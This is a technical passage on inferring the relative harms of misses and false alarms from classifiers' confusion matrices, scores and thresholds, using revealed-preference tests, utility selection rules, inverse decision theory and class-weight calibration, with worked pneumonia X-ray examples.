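The data set no upper limit on the cost of perfect information. In their proof, Caplin and Dean set the cost of every unobserved strategy to infinity, which fits Networks A and B as well as the formula does. But the two cost functions make different predictions for a new network whose harms are ten times Network A's, 8 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm. Under the formula, perfect information would save this network 340 units for an extra cost of 34, so it should make no errors. If unobserved strategies have infinite costs, it should have the same confusion matrix as Network A.

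Caplin and Dean consider three general assumptions about information costs that might narrow the range: more information never costs less, choosing between two strategies at random costs no more than the average of their costs, and having no information costs nothing. They prove that whenever some cost function rationalises the data, one with all three properties does too. So no finite set of confusion matrices can refute these properties, but adopting them does give upper limits on the costs of some unobserved strategies. For example, a noisier version of Network A's information could cost no more than c_A.

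The slightly stronger assumption that information always costs more than no information can fail. In another example, a person earns 10 for a right answer and is right three-quarters of the time, but she could have taken a guaranteed 7.5 without learning anything. Her expected earnings are the same either way, so her information cannot have cost more than having none.

### One utility for each network or one for all

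The harms are unknown for real classifiers, so we have to find utilities and costs together. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy do this in two ways. The first is the separate-utility model, in which each network k has its own utility u_k and all networks share the cost function C. The analyst looks for utilities and costs that satisfy NIAS for every network and the pairwise inequality for every pair.

In the shared-utility model, all networks have the same utility u but differ in their sensitivity to the information cost, a positive number λ_k. Network k maximises the value of its information minus λ_k × C. The pairwise inequality becomes

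V(k) − λ_k c_k ≥ V(j) − λ_k c_j

where V(k) is the value of network k's information under the shared utility. There is no need to consider relabelling here, because NIAS already makes every network's labels the best ones under u. Dividing through by λ_k shows that the shared-utility model is a special case of the separate-utility one, in which the networks' utilities are all multiples of each other. A network that is less sensitive to cost behaves like one with more at stake.

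In the shared-utility model, if network j's information is worth more than network k's under u, it must also cost more, and network j must be no more sensitive to cost than network k. Network B has 15 fewer misses and 180 more false alarms than Network A, so its information is worth more when the cost ratio r is below 15/180, about 0.083, and less when r is above that. NIAS leaves open the interval from 0.025 to 0.35, which includes values of r on both sides of this threshold, so the model can rank the two networks by cost only after the analyst has chosen a utility. The model does not narrow that interval either, since suitable c_k and λ_k exist for any shared utility that satisfies NIAS.

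NIAC allows fewer rescalings of the utilities than NIAS does. Under NIAS we could multiply any one network's utilities by 10. Under NIAC this would also make its gains from other networks' information ten times as large, and the comparisons might no longer hold. We can still multiply all the utilities and all the costs by the same number. We can also still add to the utilities a number that depends only on the true class, since this raises the value of every network's information equally.

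The separate-utility model has many more unknowns than the shared-utility model. With K networks and n classes, it has K × (n² + 1) unknowns, because each network has n² utilities and one cost. Both models have K × n × (n − 1) NIAS inequalities and K × (K − 1) pairwise ones. For 20 networks and ten classes, the separate-utility model has 2,020 unknowns and 2,180 inequalities. The shared-utility model has the same number of inequalities but only n² + 2K unknowns, or 140. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy count n² + K, which would be 120, but each network has both an unknown cost and an unknown sensitivity.

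The larger problem has the advantage that all its inequalities are linear once we replace the choice of the best new label with a list of linear inequalities. Standard solvers then either find a solution or show that none exists. In the shared-utility model, the product λ_k × c_k multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is not convex in all its unknowns together. But if we first find a utility u that satisfies NIAS and keep it fixed, dividing the inequality by λ_k makes it linear in c_k and 1/λ_k.

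The cost formula for the shared-utility model needs the same factor:

C(α) = the largest value, over networks k, of c_k + (1/λ_k) × [V(α) − V(k)]

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's paper uses the factor λ_k instead of 1/λ_k. That would be right if λ_k multiplied the utility, but in their definition it multiplies the cost.

### The connection with Afriat's shoppers

These inequalities closely resemble Afriat's, which had one unknown utility φ_k and one positive multiplier λ_k for each week's shopping. In a theoretical paper on the connection, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that the resemblance is exact. They first turn the shopper's problem around. Afriat's economist knows the prices and looks for a utility function, whereas theirs knows the shopper's utility in each week and looks for the function that determines how much each basket costs. They then replace the baskets with information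 and the weekly utility with V(k, ·), the value of information to network k. The result is

c_j ≥ c_k + λ_k × [V(k, j) − V(k, k)]

Here λ_k multiplies the utility. If we write φ_k for −c_k, this becomes Afriat's inequality. The utility that network k would lose by switching to network j's information replaces the difference in cost between two baskets. Setting every λ_k to 1 gives the pairwise form of NIAC.

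"More" means a larger quantity of some good for a shopper, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy define it for information using the ordering by added noise. They also construct their cost functions the way Afriat constructs his utility function, which is the lowest of several straight-line functions, one for each week. C(α) is the highest of several functions, one for each network.

Letting the multipliers vary weakens the condition. Afriat's inequalities have a solution exactly when the data satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference. For networks, the axiom forbids a cycle in which every network would do at least as well with the next network's information and at least one would do strictly better. The axiom depends only on whether each network would gain or lose, while NIAC adds up the gains and losses.

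An example from Caplin and Dean separates the two. A person faces two problems, each with two equally likely states. In the first, a right answer earns 10 in one state and 20 in the other, and she is right two-thirds of the time. In the second, a right answer earns 10 in either state, and she is right three-quarters of the time. On average she earns 10 in the first problem and 7.5 in the second, 17.5 in total. If she swapped her information between the problems, she would earn 11.25 and 6.67, about 17.92 in total. Her choices violate NIAC because she was more careful where less was at stake. But only the first problem gains from the swap, so the other axiom holds. With a multiplier of 0.5 for the first problem and 1 for the second, the inequalities have a solution in which the second problem's information costs between 0.625 and 0.83 more than the first's.

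For classifiers, the distinction matters only when the analyst knows the utilities in a common unit, such as patients harmed or money lost. In the separate-utility model, each network's utility u_k is unknown, including its scale, so it can absorb any multiplier λ_k. NIAC is then no stricter than the weaker axiom.

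## Choosing one utility from the feasible set

Network A's labels are consistent with any cost ratio r from 0.025 to 0.89, so a miss could be anywhere from 1.1 to 40.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Most analysts would rather report one number. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy want a single representative utility that ranks the classes by the value of a correct label. Wójcik, Kadziński and Ciomek (2022), in *Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting*, face the same problem when inferring a person's standards from a few examples that the person has sorted. They argue that non-experts can examine one model more easily than infinitely many, and that the person can object if it looks wrong. A classifier can't give that feedback, so the rule for choosing the utility matters more.

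To compare the rules on Network A, suppose that only correct labels have utility, v_s for flagging a sick patient and v_h for clearing a healthy one. Then r = v_h / v_s.

### Maximum margin

One rule picks the utility for which the inequalities hold by the widest margin. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, use one margin for NIAS and another for the pairwise NIAC comparisons:

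maximise ε₁ + ε₂

subject to: every NIAS sum ≤ −ε₁, every NIAC difference ≤ −ε₂, and 0 ≤ u ≤ 1

Their printed formula minimises the margins, which would push them towards zero, but their text describes maximising them. The formula also omits the limit on u. Without some limit, the margins have no maximum, because doubling all the utilities and costs doubles both margins. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy instead divide the margin by the sum of the squared utilities. That ratio has no maximum either, because halving all the utilities and costs halves the margin but quarters the divisor, which doubles the ratio.

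For Network A alone, only NIAS applies. With the larger utility, v_s, set to 1, the conditions are

0.471 − 0.529r ≥ ε (flagged X-rays)

0.976r − 0.024 ≥ ε (cleared X-rays)

Raising r reduces the first margin and increases the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at r = 0.33. A miss is then 3 times as bad as a false alarm. At this ratio, flagging becomes the better label when the chance of pneumonia reaches 24.7%, halfway between the two revealed posteriors, 2.4% and 47.1%.

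The estimate of r depends on how we write NIAS. Multiplying each inequality by the share of X-rays that received the label doesn't change which utilities satisfy them, but it changes the margins to 0.08 − 0.09r and 0.81r − 0.02. These are equal at r = 0.11, the odds of sickness in the whole test set. This version gives 0.11 for every network tested on these X-rays, so its estimate contains no information about the network.

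Requiring a margin excludes constant utilities and also narrows the feasible set without any new data. A margin of 0.1 shrinks Network A's interval to 0.13–0.70.

### The sparsest utility

A sparse utility has few entries that differ from zero. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy look for one by minimising the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. They fix the scale with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. For the shared-utility model, the problem is

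minimise ‖u‖₁

subject to: the NIAS and NIAC inequalities, and ‖u‖₂ = 1

The paper describes its parameters as the output of convex feasibility algorithms, but the problem is not convex because the utilities must have an L2 norm of 1. In a convex problem, the average of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and any local minimum is the best solution overall. Here, the permitted utilities lie on the surface of a sphere, so the average of two different ones lies inside the sphere and is not permitted.

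In the ball-counting experiment, the answers at the low stakes allowed a ratio between 0.43 and 1.85. The L1 norm has a local minimum at each end of this interval, so a solver could stop at either one. The norm is highest at the true ratio of 1, which makes the true ratio the worst choice when minimising the norm.

For Network A, the L1 norm rises from 1.02 at r = 0.025 to 1.41 at r = 0.89. The sparsest utility is therefore at the lower edge, where a miss is 40.5 times as bad as a false alarm. NIAS requires both v_s and v_h to be positive, so the rule can't set either to zero and only makes one of them as small as the data allow.

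For a ten-class network that labels 90% of each class correctly and spreads its errors evenly, maximum margin gives every class the same utility. The sparsest utility makes one class worth 81 times as much as each of the others, and any of the ten can be that class, so there are ten equally good answers. This is a reason to be wary of the published sparsest utilities, one of which makes a correct "truck" worth about 100 times a correct "ship".

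Jain and Krishnamurthy avoid the sphere by fixing the margins in advance instead of the L2 norm:

minimise ‖u‖₁

subject to: every NIAS sum ≤ −ε₁ and every NIAC difference ≤ −ε₂

This problem is convex, and standard linear programming can solve it. The margins are chosen by trial and error, but for Network A alone, changing ε₁ only rescales the utilities, so r is always 0.33. Maximum margin gives the same value, because minimising total utility for a given margin is equivalent to maximising the margin for a given total utility. So of two problems that are both presented as finding the sparsest utility, one makes a miss 40 times as bad as a false alarm and the other makes it 3 times as bad.

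### Centres of the set

Several rules select a point in the middle of the feasible set. The Chebyshev centre is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set. The analytic centre maximises the product of the amounts by which the inequalities hold, and the centroid is the average of all points in the set. If we fix v_s at 1, the feasible set is an interval for r, and all three rules give its midpoint, 0.46.

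If we fix v_h at 1 instead, the unknown is the harm of a miss, which runs from 1.1 to 40.5. The midpoint of that range is 20.8, which gives r = 0.048. A miss is now 21 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 2.2 times, although neither the data nor the rule has changed. The geometric mean of the two endpoints gives r = 0.15 whichever utility we fix.

Other rules ignore a utility's scale and treat it as a direction. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) uses the circumcentre, the axis of the narrowest cone that contains the feasible set. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023) instead proposes the incentre, the direction furthest from the edges of the set, because finding it is a tractable convex problem, while finding the circumcentre is NP-hard. With only two utilities, both rules choose the direction midway between the edges, which gives r = 0.39.

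Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give a practical justification for using the centroid. They infer rewards from an expert's behaviour and use them to choose a course of action in a new environment, where rewards that explain the expert's behaviour equally well may make different actions optimal. The course of action with the smallest average loss over a set of rewards is the best one for the set's centroid. But the feasible set is unbounded, so an analyst has to bound it before averaging. Lazzati and Metelli show that a seemingly neutral uniform average over a cube makes some behaviours more likely than others before anyone has observed the expert, and they construct different bounds to remove this bias. The choice of bounds also affects the centroid for Network A, which is r = 0.46 if the two utilities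 for correct labels are limited to between 0 and 1, but 0.41 if all four entries can vary between 0 and 1.

Some evidence supports central rules. Wójcik and colleagues compared sixteen procedures on problems with a known true model, and those that found some kind of centre were among the best at recovering the model. The result depends on which true models the test problems contain, and nobody knows which utilities are common for classifiers.

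### One network, seven answers

| Rule | r for Network A | Harm of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, miss fixed at 1 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Incentre or circumcentre | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| Maximum margin | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.15 | 6.8 |
| Maximum margin, weighted by group size | 0.11 | 9.0 |
| Midpoint, false alarm fixed at 1 | 0.048 | 20.8 |
| Sparsest, L2 norm fixed | 0.025 | 40.5 |

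All seven values come from the same 1,000 X-rays, so they differ only because of the rules used to choose them. The differences would matter to anyone who used r to make further decisions. For a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia, the first three values favour clearing and the other four favour flagging. Network A's labels are consistent with either choice, because 20% lies between the revealed posteriors of its two groups.

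### Sampling error and lack of identification

Network A's miss rate has one true value, and more data bring the estimate closer to it. The 95% range around the estimate of 20% is about 12% to 28% with 100 sick patients, and would be about 19% to 21% with 10,000.

An r chosen by one of these rules also has a sampling error, which shrinks as the number of X-rays grows. For maximum margin, the 95% range is about 0.28 to 0.37 with 1,000 X-rays and 0.324 to 0.333 with 100,000. For the sparsest utility, it is 0.017 to 0.037 with 1,000 and about 0.024 to 0.026 with 100,000. The two rules' ranges don't overlap at either sample size, and more data narrows them without bringing them together. Each range describes how precisely we know the rule's output, not how close that output is to a true r. Reporting "0.33, plus or minus 0.04" would give readers the impression that the X-rays had ruled out 0.15,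 which they hadn't.

Jain and Krishnamurthy warn that the maximum-margin utility may not be close to the true one, and they attribute this to bias in the observed data. But the gap would remain even with unlimited X-rays. They call the set-valued estimates "consistent" because the true utility always satisfies the inequalities. In statistics, "consistent" usually means that an estimate converges to the true value as data accumulate, which theirs need not do.

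### Do more classifiers close the set?

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy attribute the width of the feasible set to the finite number of networks. They state that the set converges to a point if and only if the inequalities still hold as the number of networks goes to infinity. They give no proof, and in their conclusion they leave the test's behaviour with infinitely many networks to future work.

The feasible set never shrinks to a single point, because halving all the utilities and costs always gives another solution. Even if we ignore scale, a million copies of Network A would satisfy the inequalities and still allow any r from 0.025 to 0.89.

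Distinct networks don't solve the problem either, because the common cost function can absorb any change in utility that is the same for every network. In the earlier two-network example, a miss did 0.80 units of harm for Network A and 0.95 for Network B, a false alarm did 0.20 and 0.05, and each network's information could cost 20. If every false alarm becomes 0.05 units worse for both networks, and the cost of each network's information falls by 0.05 for every false alarm it leads to, the costs become 15.5 for Network A and 6.5 for Network B. Under Network A's harms, harm plus cost is still 54 with its own information (38.5 + 15.5) and 78 with Network B's (71.5 + 6.5). All the comparisons stay the same, but Network A's r rises from 0.25 to 0.31, and Network B's doubles from 0.053 to 0.105.

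The same change works for any number of networks, as long as the new ratios don't make relabelling worthwhile. Even if we added infinitely many networks with errors and harms between those of A and B, Network A's r could still take at least every value from 0.22 to 0.35.

Even for Afriat's shoppers, inferring a unique preference ordering from unlimited data requires a further assumption. Krishnamurthy cites a 1978 result by Mas-Colell that it is enough for the utility function to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a limit on how steeply it can rise or fall.

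### What would narrow it

Known changes in incentives are more useful than extra networks alone. Suppose a designer halves the harm of a false alarm, keeps the harm of a miss the same, and obtains Network D, which flags 60 sick patients and 405 healthy ones. Under NIAS, Network D's cost ratio must lie between 40/495 and 60/405, or about 0.08 to 0.15. Since that ratio is half of the original r, r must lie between 0.16 and 0.30.

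Network D gives tight limits because its labels are only weakly related to the disease. With the known factor of one half, the interval has to contain 0.22. Without that factor, it would have had to contain 0.11, so we would have learned little from the limits. Several known factors could even produce intervals that don't overlap, which would show that the model was wrong. The method assumes that training responds to the change in incentives as the model predicts.

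Another option is to assume a form for the information cost. If it is λ times mutual information, measured with natural logarithms, the optimal labels satisfy

harm of a miss / λ = ln[ p(sick | flag) / p(sick | clear) ]

harm of a false alarm / λ = ln[ p(healthy | clear) / p(healthy | flag) ]

For Network A, the right-hand sides are 2.97 and 0.61, so r = 0.21 and a miss is about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. One confusion matrix is now enough to determine r, but the result depends on the assumed form of the cost. If the cost is quadratic, meaning proportional to the average squared change in the probability of pneumonia, r is 0.33. This is also the maximum-margin value, and the two methods give the same r for any two-class network whose labels are informative. An analyst who rejects the quadratic cost as arbitrary therefore has little reason to trust maximum margin more.

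Unlike a selection rule, an assumption about the cost can conflict with data from other networks. With a mutual-information cost, r is 0.21 for Network A and 0.084 for Network B. This difference is too large to be sampling error, so the two networks can't share a utility function if the cost has this form.

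## Estimating the cost ratio from scores and thresholds

Network A's labels are consistent with any cost ratio r from 0.025 to 0.89, and each selection rule or assumed information cost gives a different value in that range. Data on individual X-rays can narrow the range without a selection rule or an assumed information cost. Suppose we know each X-ray's chance of pneumonia, and Network A flags every X-ray with a chance of at least 20% and clears the rest. If some X-rays have chances just below 20% and others just above, only one cost ratio makes this the best policy.

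### From a threshold to a cost ratio

As noted earlier, flagging is the better label when the odds of sickness are at least r. For an X-ray with a chance q of pneumonia, the odds are q / (1 − q). They rise with q, so the best policy is to flag every X-ray from some probability t upwards. At t both labels have the same expected harm and the odds equal r, which gives

r = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.2 gives r = 0.25, so a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, the two errors are equally bad, and at 0.01, a miss is 99 times as bad.

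With labels alone, the threshold could be anywhere between the two revealed posteriors, 2.4% and 47%. Individual probabilities narrow this range by showing us the borderline cases. If the highest probability among the cleared X-rays is 18% and the lowest among the flagged ones is 21%, the threshold lies between them, so r must be between 0.22 and 0.27, whatever the network's information cost.

They can also show that no cost ratio fits. In an earlier example, 70 of the X-rays that Network A flagged scored lower than the other flagged ones, and only one of the 70 came from a sick patient. Flagging this group is optimal only if r is at most 1/69, about 0.014. But clearing the 830 X-rays it cleared, 20 of them from sick patients, is optimal only if r is at least 0.025.

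The formula uses the true frequency of pneumonia at the threshold. A calibrated score equals that frequency, but an analyst has to check the calibration, and only X-rays scored near the threshold are useful for this. If 8 of 40 X-rays scored close to 0.2 show pneumonia, the 95% range for the frequency is about 8% to 32%, and the corresponding range for r is 0.08 to 0.48. With 4,000 such X-rays and the same proportion showing pneumonia, the range for r would be 0.23 to 0.27.

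The estimate describes the network and its threshold together, so a hospital that lowers the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 changes r from 0.25 to 0.11 without retraining the network. Many classifiers have no deliberately chosen threshold and return the class with the highest score. In a two-class problem with calibrated scores, this means t = 0.5 and r = 1, which may reflect only a programmer's default. Network A's labels can't have come from this rule applied to calibrated scores, because its interval for r excludes 1. Either someone set a lower threshold or the scores overstate the chance of pneumonia.

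### Inverse decision theory

Inverse decision theory uses a person's decisions and the relevant probabilities to infer how they weigh harms. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, credit the idea to Davies and to Swartz and colleagues, who applied it to doctors' treatment decisions. Laidlaw and Russell add an analysis of how many decisions an observer needs to make this inference.

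In the main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The observer sees the patient's records and the doctor's decision, and knows q, the probability of a heart attack given those records. The observer doesn't know c, the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. An optimal doctor treats a patient whenever q is at least c, so c is the threshold t, and the cost ratio is r = c / (1 − c).

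Decisions about obvious cases contain no information about c. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test is negative, however much they worry about an epidemic. But people may disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, depending on how they weigh freedom of movement against public health. If every probability is 0 or 1, two decision makers with c = 0.3 and c = 0.7 will always decide alike. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any method of estimating c can then be badly wrong at least half the time, however many decisions it uses.

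When there are uncertain cases, the number of decisions needed depends on how many are close to the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell write p_c for the density of cases there, so that a band of width ε on either side of c contains a share of at least p_c × ε. To estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions. The proof needs just one case in each of the two bands. The lower one is a case the doctor didn't treat and the upper one is a case she did, so any threshold that fits both is within ε of c. The chance that all m cases miss a given band is at most (1 − p_c × ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−m × p_c × ε). With m as large as the formula requires, this is at most δ/2 for each band, or δ for both together.

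Suppose c is 0.2, and we want to know it to within 0.02 with 95% probability. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each band contains 2% of cases and 185 decisions are enough. We then know that r is between 0.22 and 0.28. If each band contains only 0.2% of cases, we need 1,845 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also show that no method could do much better in general. For example, when the probabilities are spread evenly, there are some problems where no method can reach this accuracy with 14 decisions or fewer.

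The required number of decisions grows in proportion to 1/ε, so halving the error takes twice as many, whereas halving the error in an estimated frequency, such as Network A's miss rate, takes four times as many. The faster rate depends on the observer knowing every q exactly, which Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge is rarely true in practice. An analyst who estimates those probabilities from labelled X-rays gets the slower rate.

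A gap in the probabilities also prevents a point estimate. If every X-ray has a chance of pneumonia either below 5% or above 60%, r can be anywhere between 0.05 and 1.5, and more X-rays with the same gap won't narrow that range. A very accurate network may have few borderline cases, which makes its threshold hard to estimate and is also why its confusion matrix gives a wide interval.

### Decision makers with limited rules

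A doctor may ignore some of the records. Laidlaw and Russell model this by assuming that she picks the best rule from a restricted class, such as rules that use only blood pressure and heart rate. Suppose a patient's chance of a heart attack is 40% given everything in the records but only 10% given those two measurements, and the doctor doesn't treat. An observer who uses the full records would conclude that c is at least 0.4, but the decision shows only that c is at least 0.1.

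The solution is to replace q with what Laidlaw and Russell call the induced posterior probability. For a given patient, this is the value of c at which the best rule in the class switches from treating to not treating. When the class consists of all rules that use certain measurements, the induced posterior probability equals the probability given those measurements. The sample-size formula stays the same as long as raising c only changes decisions from treating to not treating.

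A network also uses only part of the information in an X-ray. A panel of radiologists might look at an X-ray and give the patient a 60% chance of pneumonia, when only 10% of patients whose X-rays get the same score from the network have it. An analyst judging the network's threshold needs the 10% figure, and can estimate it from the scores without knowing which features the network used.

The problem is harder if the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor ignores, because the observer must then infer both the measurements she uses and c from the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell show that this is possible under a further smoothness condition, but the number of decisions their guarantee requires grows with 1/ε² and with the variety of rules the doctor might be using. For some problems, the growth with 1/ε² is unavoidable.

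If we assume only that the decision maker is close to optimal, no amount of data is enough to determine the cost ratio r. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have probabilities between 0.2 and 0.3, averaging 0.25, and the doctor treats them. This is the best decision if c is 0.2. If c is 0.3, a false alarm does 0.3 units of harm and a miss does 0.7, so treating the 10 patients does 2.25 units of harm and not treating them does 1.75. The mistake does only half a unit of extra harm per 1,000 patients, less than a single miss. A hospital could easily make a mistake of that size by choosing a threshold of 0.2 because it is a round number. If we allow for such mistakes, r could be 0.25 or 0.43.

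Real decisions may not fit any single threshold. Suppose a doctor treats patients with probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.70 but not patients with probabilities of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.35. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes two common measures of fit for such data, the distance between observed and optimal decisions and how much worse the observed decisions are than the optimal ones. Minimising the number of decisions that don't fit puts the threshold between 0.35 and 0.60, with only the patient at 0.10 as an exception. Minimising the extra expected harm puts it between 0.30 and 0.35. According to the paper, different measures of fit give different estimates, and these estimates come without any measure of uncertainty.

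Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for different groups of patients, for example those with and without insurance, to test whether a decision maker treats them by the same standard. With a classifier, the estimates can differ even when nobody decided to treat the groups differently. Suppose a network flags every X-ray with a score of at least 0.2, but the frequency of pneumonia at a score of 0.2 is 20% in one hospital and 30% in another. The estimates of r will be 0.25 and 0.43, although the network uses the same threshold for both hospitals.

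### How a class weight changes the scores

When scores are not calibrated, the size and pattern of the error can be evidence about the training loss. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, work out the effect of a class weight. Suppose the loss multiplies the penalty on sick patients by w. For an X-ray with a chance q of pneumonia, the expected penalty for giving it the score s is

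−w × q × ln(s) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − s)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to s is zero, so w × q / s = (1 − q) / (1 − s). Rearranging gives

s / (1 − s) = w × q / (1 − q)

A class weight of w multiplies the odds by w, so the best score is q when w = 1. With w = 21, an X-ray with a 4.5% chance of pneumonia gets a score of 0.5.

Caplin and his co-authors know the weight and use this relationship to correct the scores. An observer who doesn't know the weight can estimate it by comparing the scores with how often pneumonia occurs. Suppose 30% of the X-rays with a score of 0.9 show pneumonia. The score implies odds of 9, but the observed odds are 3/7, so w = 9 / (3/7) = 21. If the 30% comes from 100 X-rays, the 95% range for w is about 14 to 32. With 1,000 X-rays, it is about 18 to 24.

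The calculation extends to more classes. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, show that the best score for each class is then its true probability multiplied by its weight, divided by the sum of these products over all classes. For any two classes, dividing one score by the other removes the common sum:

score of cat / score of ship = (w_cat / w_ship) × (q_cat / q_ship)

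If images with scores of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.3 for "ship" are cats as often as they are ships, the weight on cats is twice the weight on ships. By comparison, the ten-class confusion matrix in the earlier example allowed the value of a ship to be anywhere from 1/81 to 81 times that of a cat.

This comparison has a catch, because w is a feature of the training loss, while the confusion matrix constrains the utility of the labels. A threshold can make the two differ. If a user flags X-rays with a score of at least s, then

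r = [s / (1 − s)] / w

With w = 21 and a threshold of 0.5, r is 1/21, or about 0.05. If the user raises the threshold to 0.9, r becomes 9/21, or about 0.43. The training loss still puts 21 times as much weight on sick patients, but the labels are now best for someone who considers a miss only 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

### The check on pneumonia X-rays

Caplin and colleagues tested their formula on the 112,120 chest X-rays described earlier, using CheXNet's network design. They write the weights as β for pneumonia and 1 − β for its absence, so w = β / (1 − β). They used β = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, which give w = 1, 9 and 99.

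The formula predicts large distortions at these weights. An X-ray with the average chance of pneumonia in this collection, about 1.3%, should get a score of about 0.013 with w = 1, 0.10 with w = 9 and 0.56 with w = 99. Choosing the class with the higher score would therefore flag an X-ray of average risk when w = 99.

Training involves random choices, so a single network's scores contain some noise. To reduce it, Caplin and his co-authors trained 400 networks and gave each X-ray the average score from 80 that were not trained on it. They repeated this for each weight. They then sorted the X-rays into ten groups by score and compared each group's average score with its share of pneumonia cases.

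With w = 1, the scores were close to the observed shares. With the other two weights, the scores were too high, more so for w = 99, but they followed the curves the formula predicts. After correction by the formula, the scores were close to the observed shares for all three weights. *Modeling Machine Learning*, by Caplin and colleagues, reports the same pattern with a weight of β = 0.7, or w = 2.3.

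This is good evidence that a known class weight leads to the expected distortion, at least for averages over many networks. The evidence is graphical, with no estimate of w or numerical measure of how well the curves fit. It doesn't show that an observer could recover the weight from a single network. Caplin and his co-authors think averaging probably explains why the corrected scores were so well calibrated, since individual deep networks are often overconfident.

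### Other causes of distorted scores

An unweighted loss can also lead to poorly calibrated scores, and *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* reports that many learning methods, including modern deep networks, have this problem. Suppose a network is overconfident, so that the odds given by its scores are the square of the true odds. The table compares it with a calibrated network whose odds a class weight of 21 has multiplied:

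| Score | Share sick, overconfident network | Implied w | Share sick, weighted network | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.5% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 4.5% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 75% | 3 | 30% | 21 |

An analyst who looked only at scores of 0.9 would wrongly conclude that the overconfident network had a class weight of 3. A true class weight multiplies the odds by the same number at every score, and in the other rows the number is different. So an analyst should estimate w at several scores and report a class weight only if the estimates agree.

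But agreement doesn't prove that the designer used a class weight. Caplin and his co-authors show that changing the mix of classes in the training data can distort the scores in the same way. Suppose a designer trains a network without weights on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, then tests it on patients of whom 10% are sick. If each group's X-rays look the same in training and testing, the odds in the scores are 9 times too high at every score, and the calculation gives w = 9. An analyst who knows the share of sick patients in the training data can correct for this, but one who has only the finished network and a test set can't tell whether the distortion came from a class weight or from the training mix.

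Even a genuine class weight may be unrelated to harm. Autor and colleagues note that a 99-to-1 weight may reflect the importance of avoiding misses, compensate for the rarity of a class, or do both. If pneumonia appears in 1.27% of the training X-rays, giving both classes equal total weight requires w = 0.9873/0.0127, or about 78. A designer could choose that number without considering how misses affect patients. To interpret 1/w as a cost ratio, we need separate evidence that the designer chose the weight to reflect harm.

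### Calibrated scores and utility

Cross-entropy and squared error are two of many strictly proper losses, whose expected value is lowest only when the score equals the true probability. For an X-ray with a chance q of pneumonia and a score s, the expected squared error is q × (1 − s)² + (1 − q) × s². Its derivative with respect to s is 2 × (s − q), which is zero only at s = q.

Caplin and colleagues use a general description of smooth losses of this kind. Each has a positive function g(s) that determines how steeply the penalty changes at different scores. The derivative of the expected loss is g(s) × (s − q), where g(s) is 2 for squared error and 1 / [s × (1 − s)] for cross-entropy. Because g(s) is never zero, the best score is always q. Adding a class weight changes the condition for the best score to

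g(s) × [(1 − q) × s − w × q × (1 − s)] = 0

The function g(s) again makes no difference, so the odds formula holds for every loss in this family, and we can estimate w without knowing which one the designer used. We also can't identify the loss from the fact that a network's scores are calibrated, because an unweighted network that reaches the minimum has the same calibrated scores with any of these losses. In practice, training stops short of the minimum, and different losses may lead to networks that have learned different things.

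Calibrated scores don't show how bad anyone considers each type of error. Suppose two hospitals use the same calibrated network and get identical scores, but choose different thresholds. One flags X-rays with a score of at least 0.2 because it considers a miss 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and the other flags those with a score of at least 0.01 because it considers a miss 99 times as bad.

A designer may have a good reason to leave the harms out of training even when they are very unequal. In pneumonia experiments by Autor and colleagues, training without weights and adjusting the scores afterwards reduced the loss by about 7% compared with training with 99-to-1 weights, when both were evaluated using those weights. A designer who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm might therefore train without a class weight and flag X-rays at a calibrated score of 0.01. The cost ratio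 would then appear only in the threshold.

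## Experiments on image classifiers and language models

The tests described so far need only a confusion matrix for each of several networks. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Behavioral Economics Approach to Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, applied them to neural networks, to their knowledge for the first time. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The training set contains 50,000 of the photographs, and the test set contains the other 10,000.

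The original experiment used five networks with between one and eight hidden layers, each trained three times, for 125, 60 and 30 epochs (passes through the training images). The networks passed NIAS and NIAC both in groups of five and as a single group of 15. But this applied one cost function to different architectures, and there is little reason to expect a one-layer network and an eight-layer network to have the same cost of learning.

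Later in 2021 they replaced this experiment with a larger one, in which each test covers a single architecture. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Jain published the journal version, *Interpretable Deep Image Classification using Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization*, in 2024. It keeps the main results and adds experiments on larger image collections.

### Twenty networks from one design

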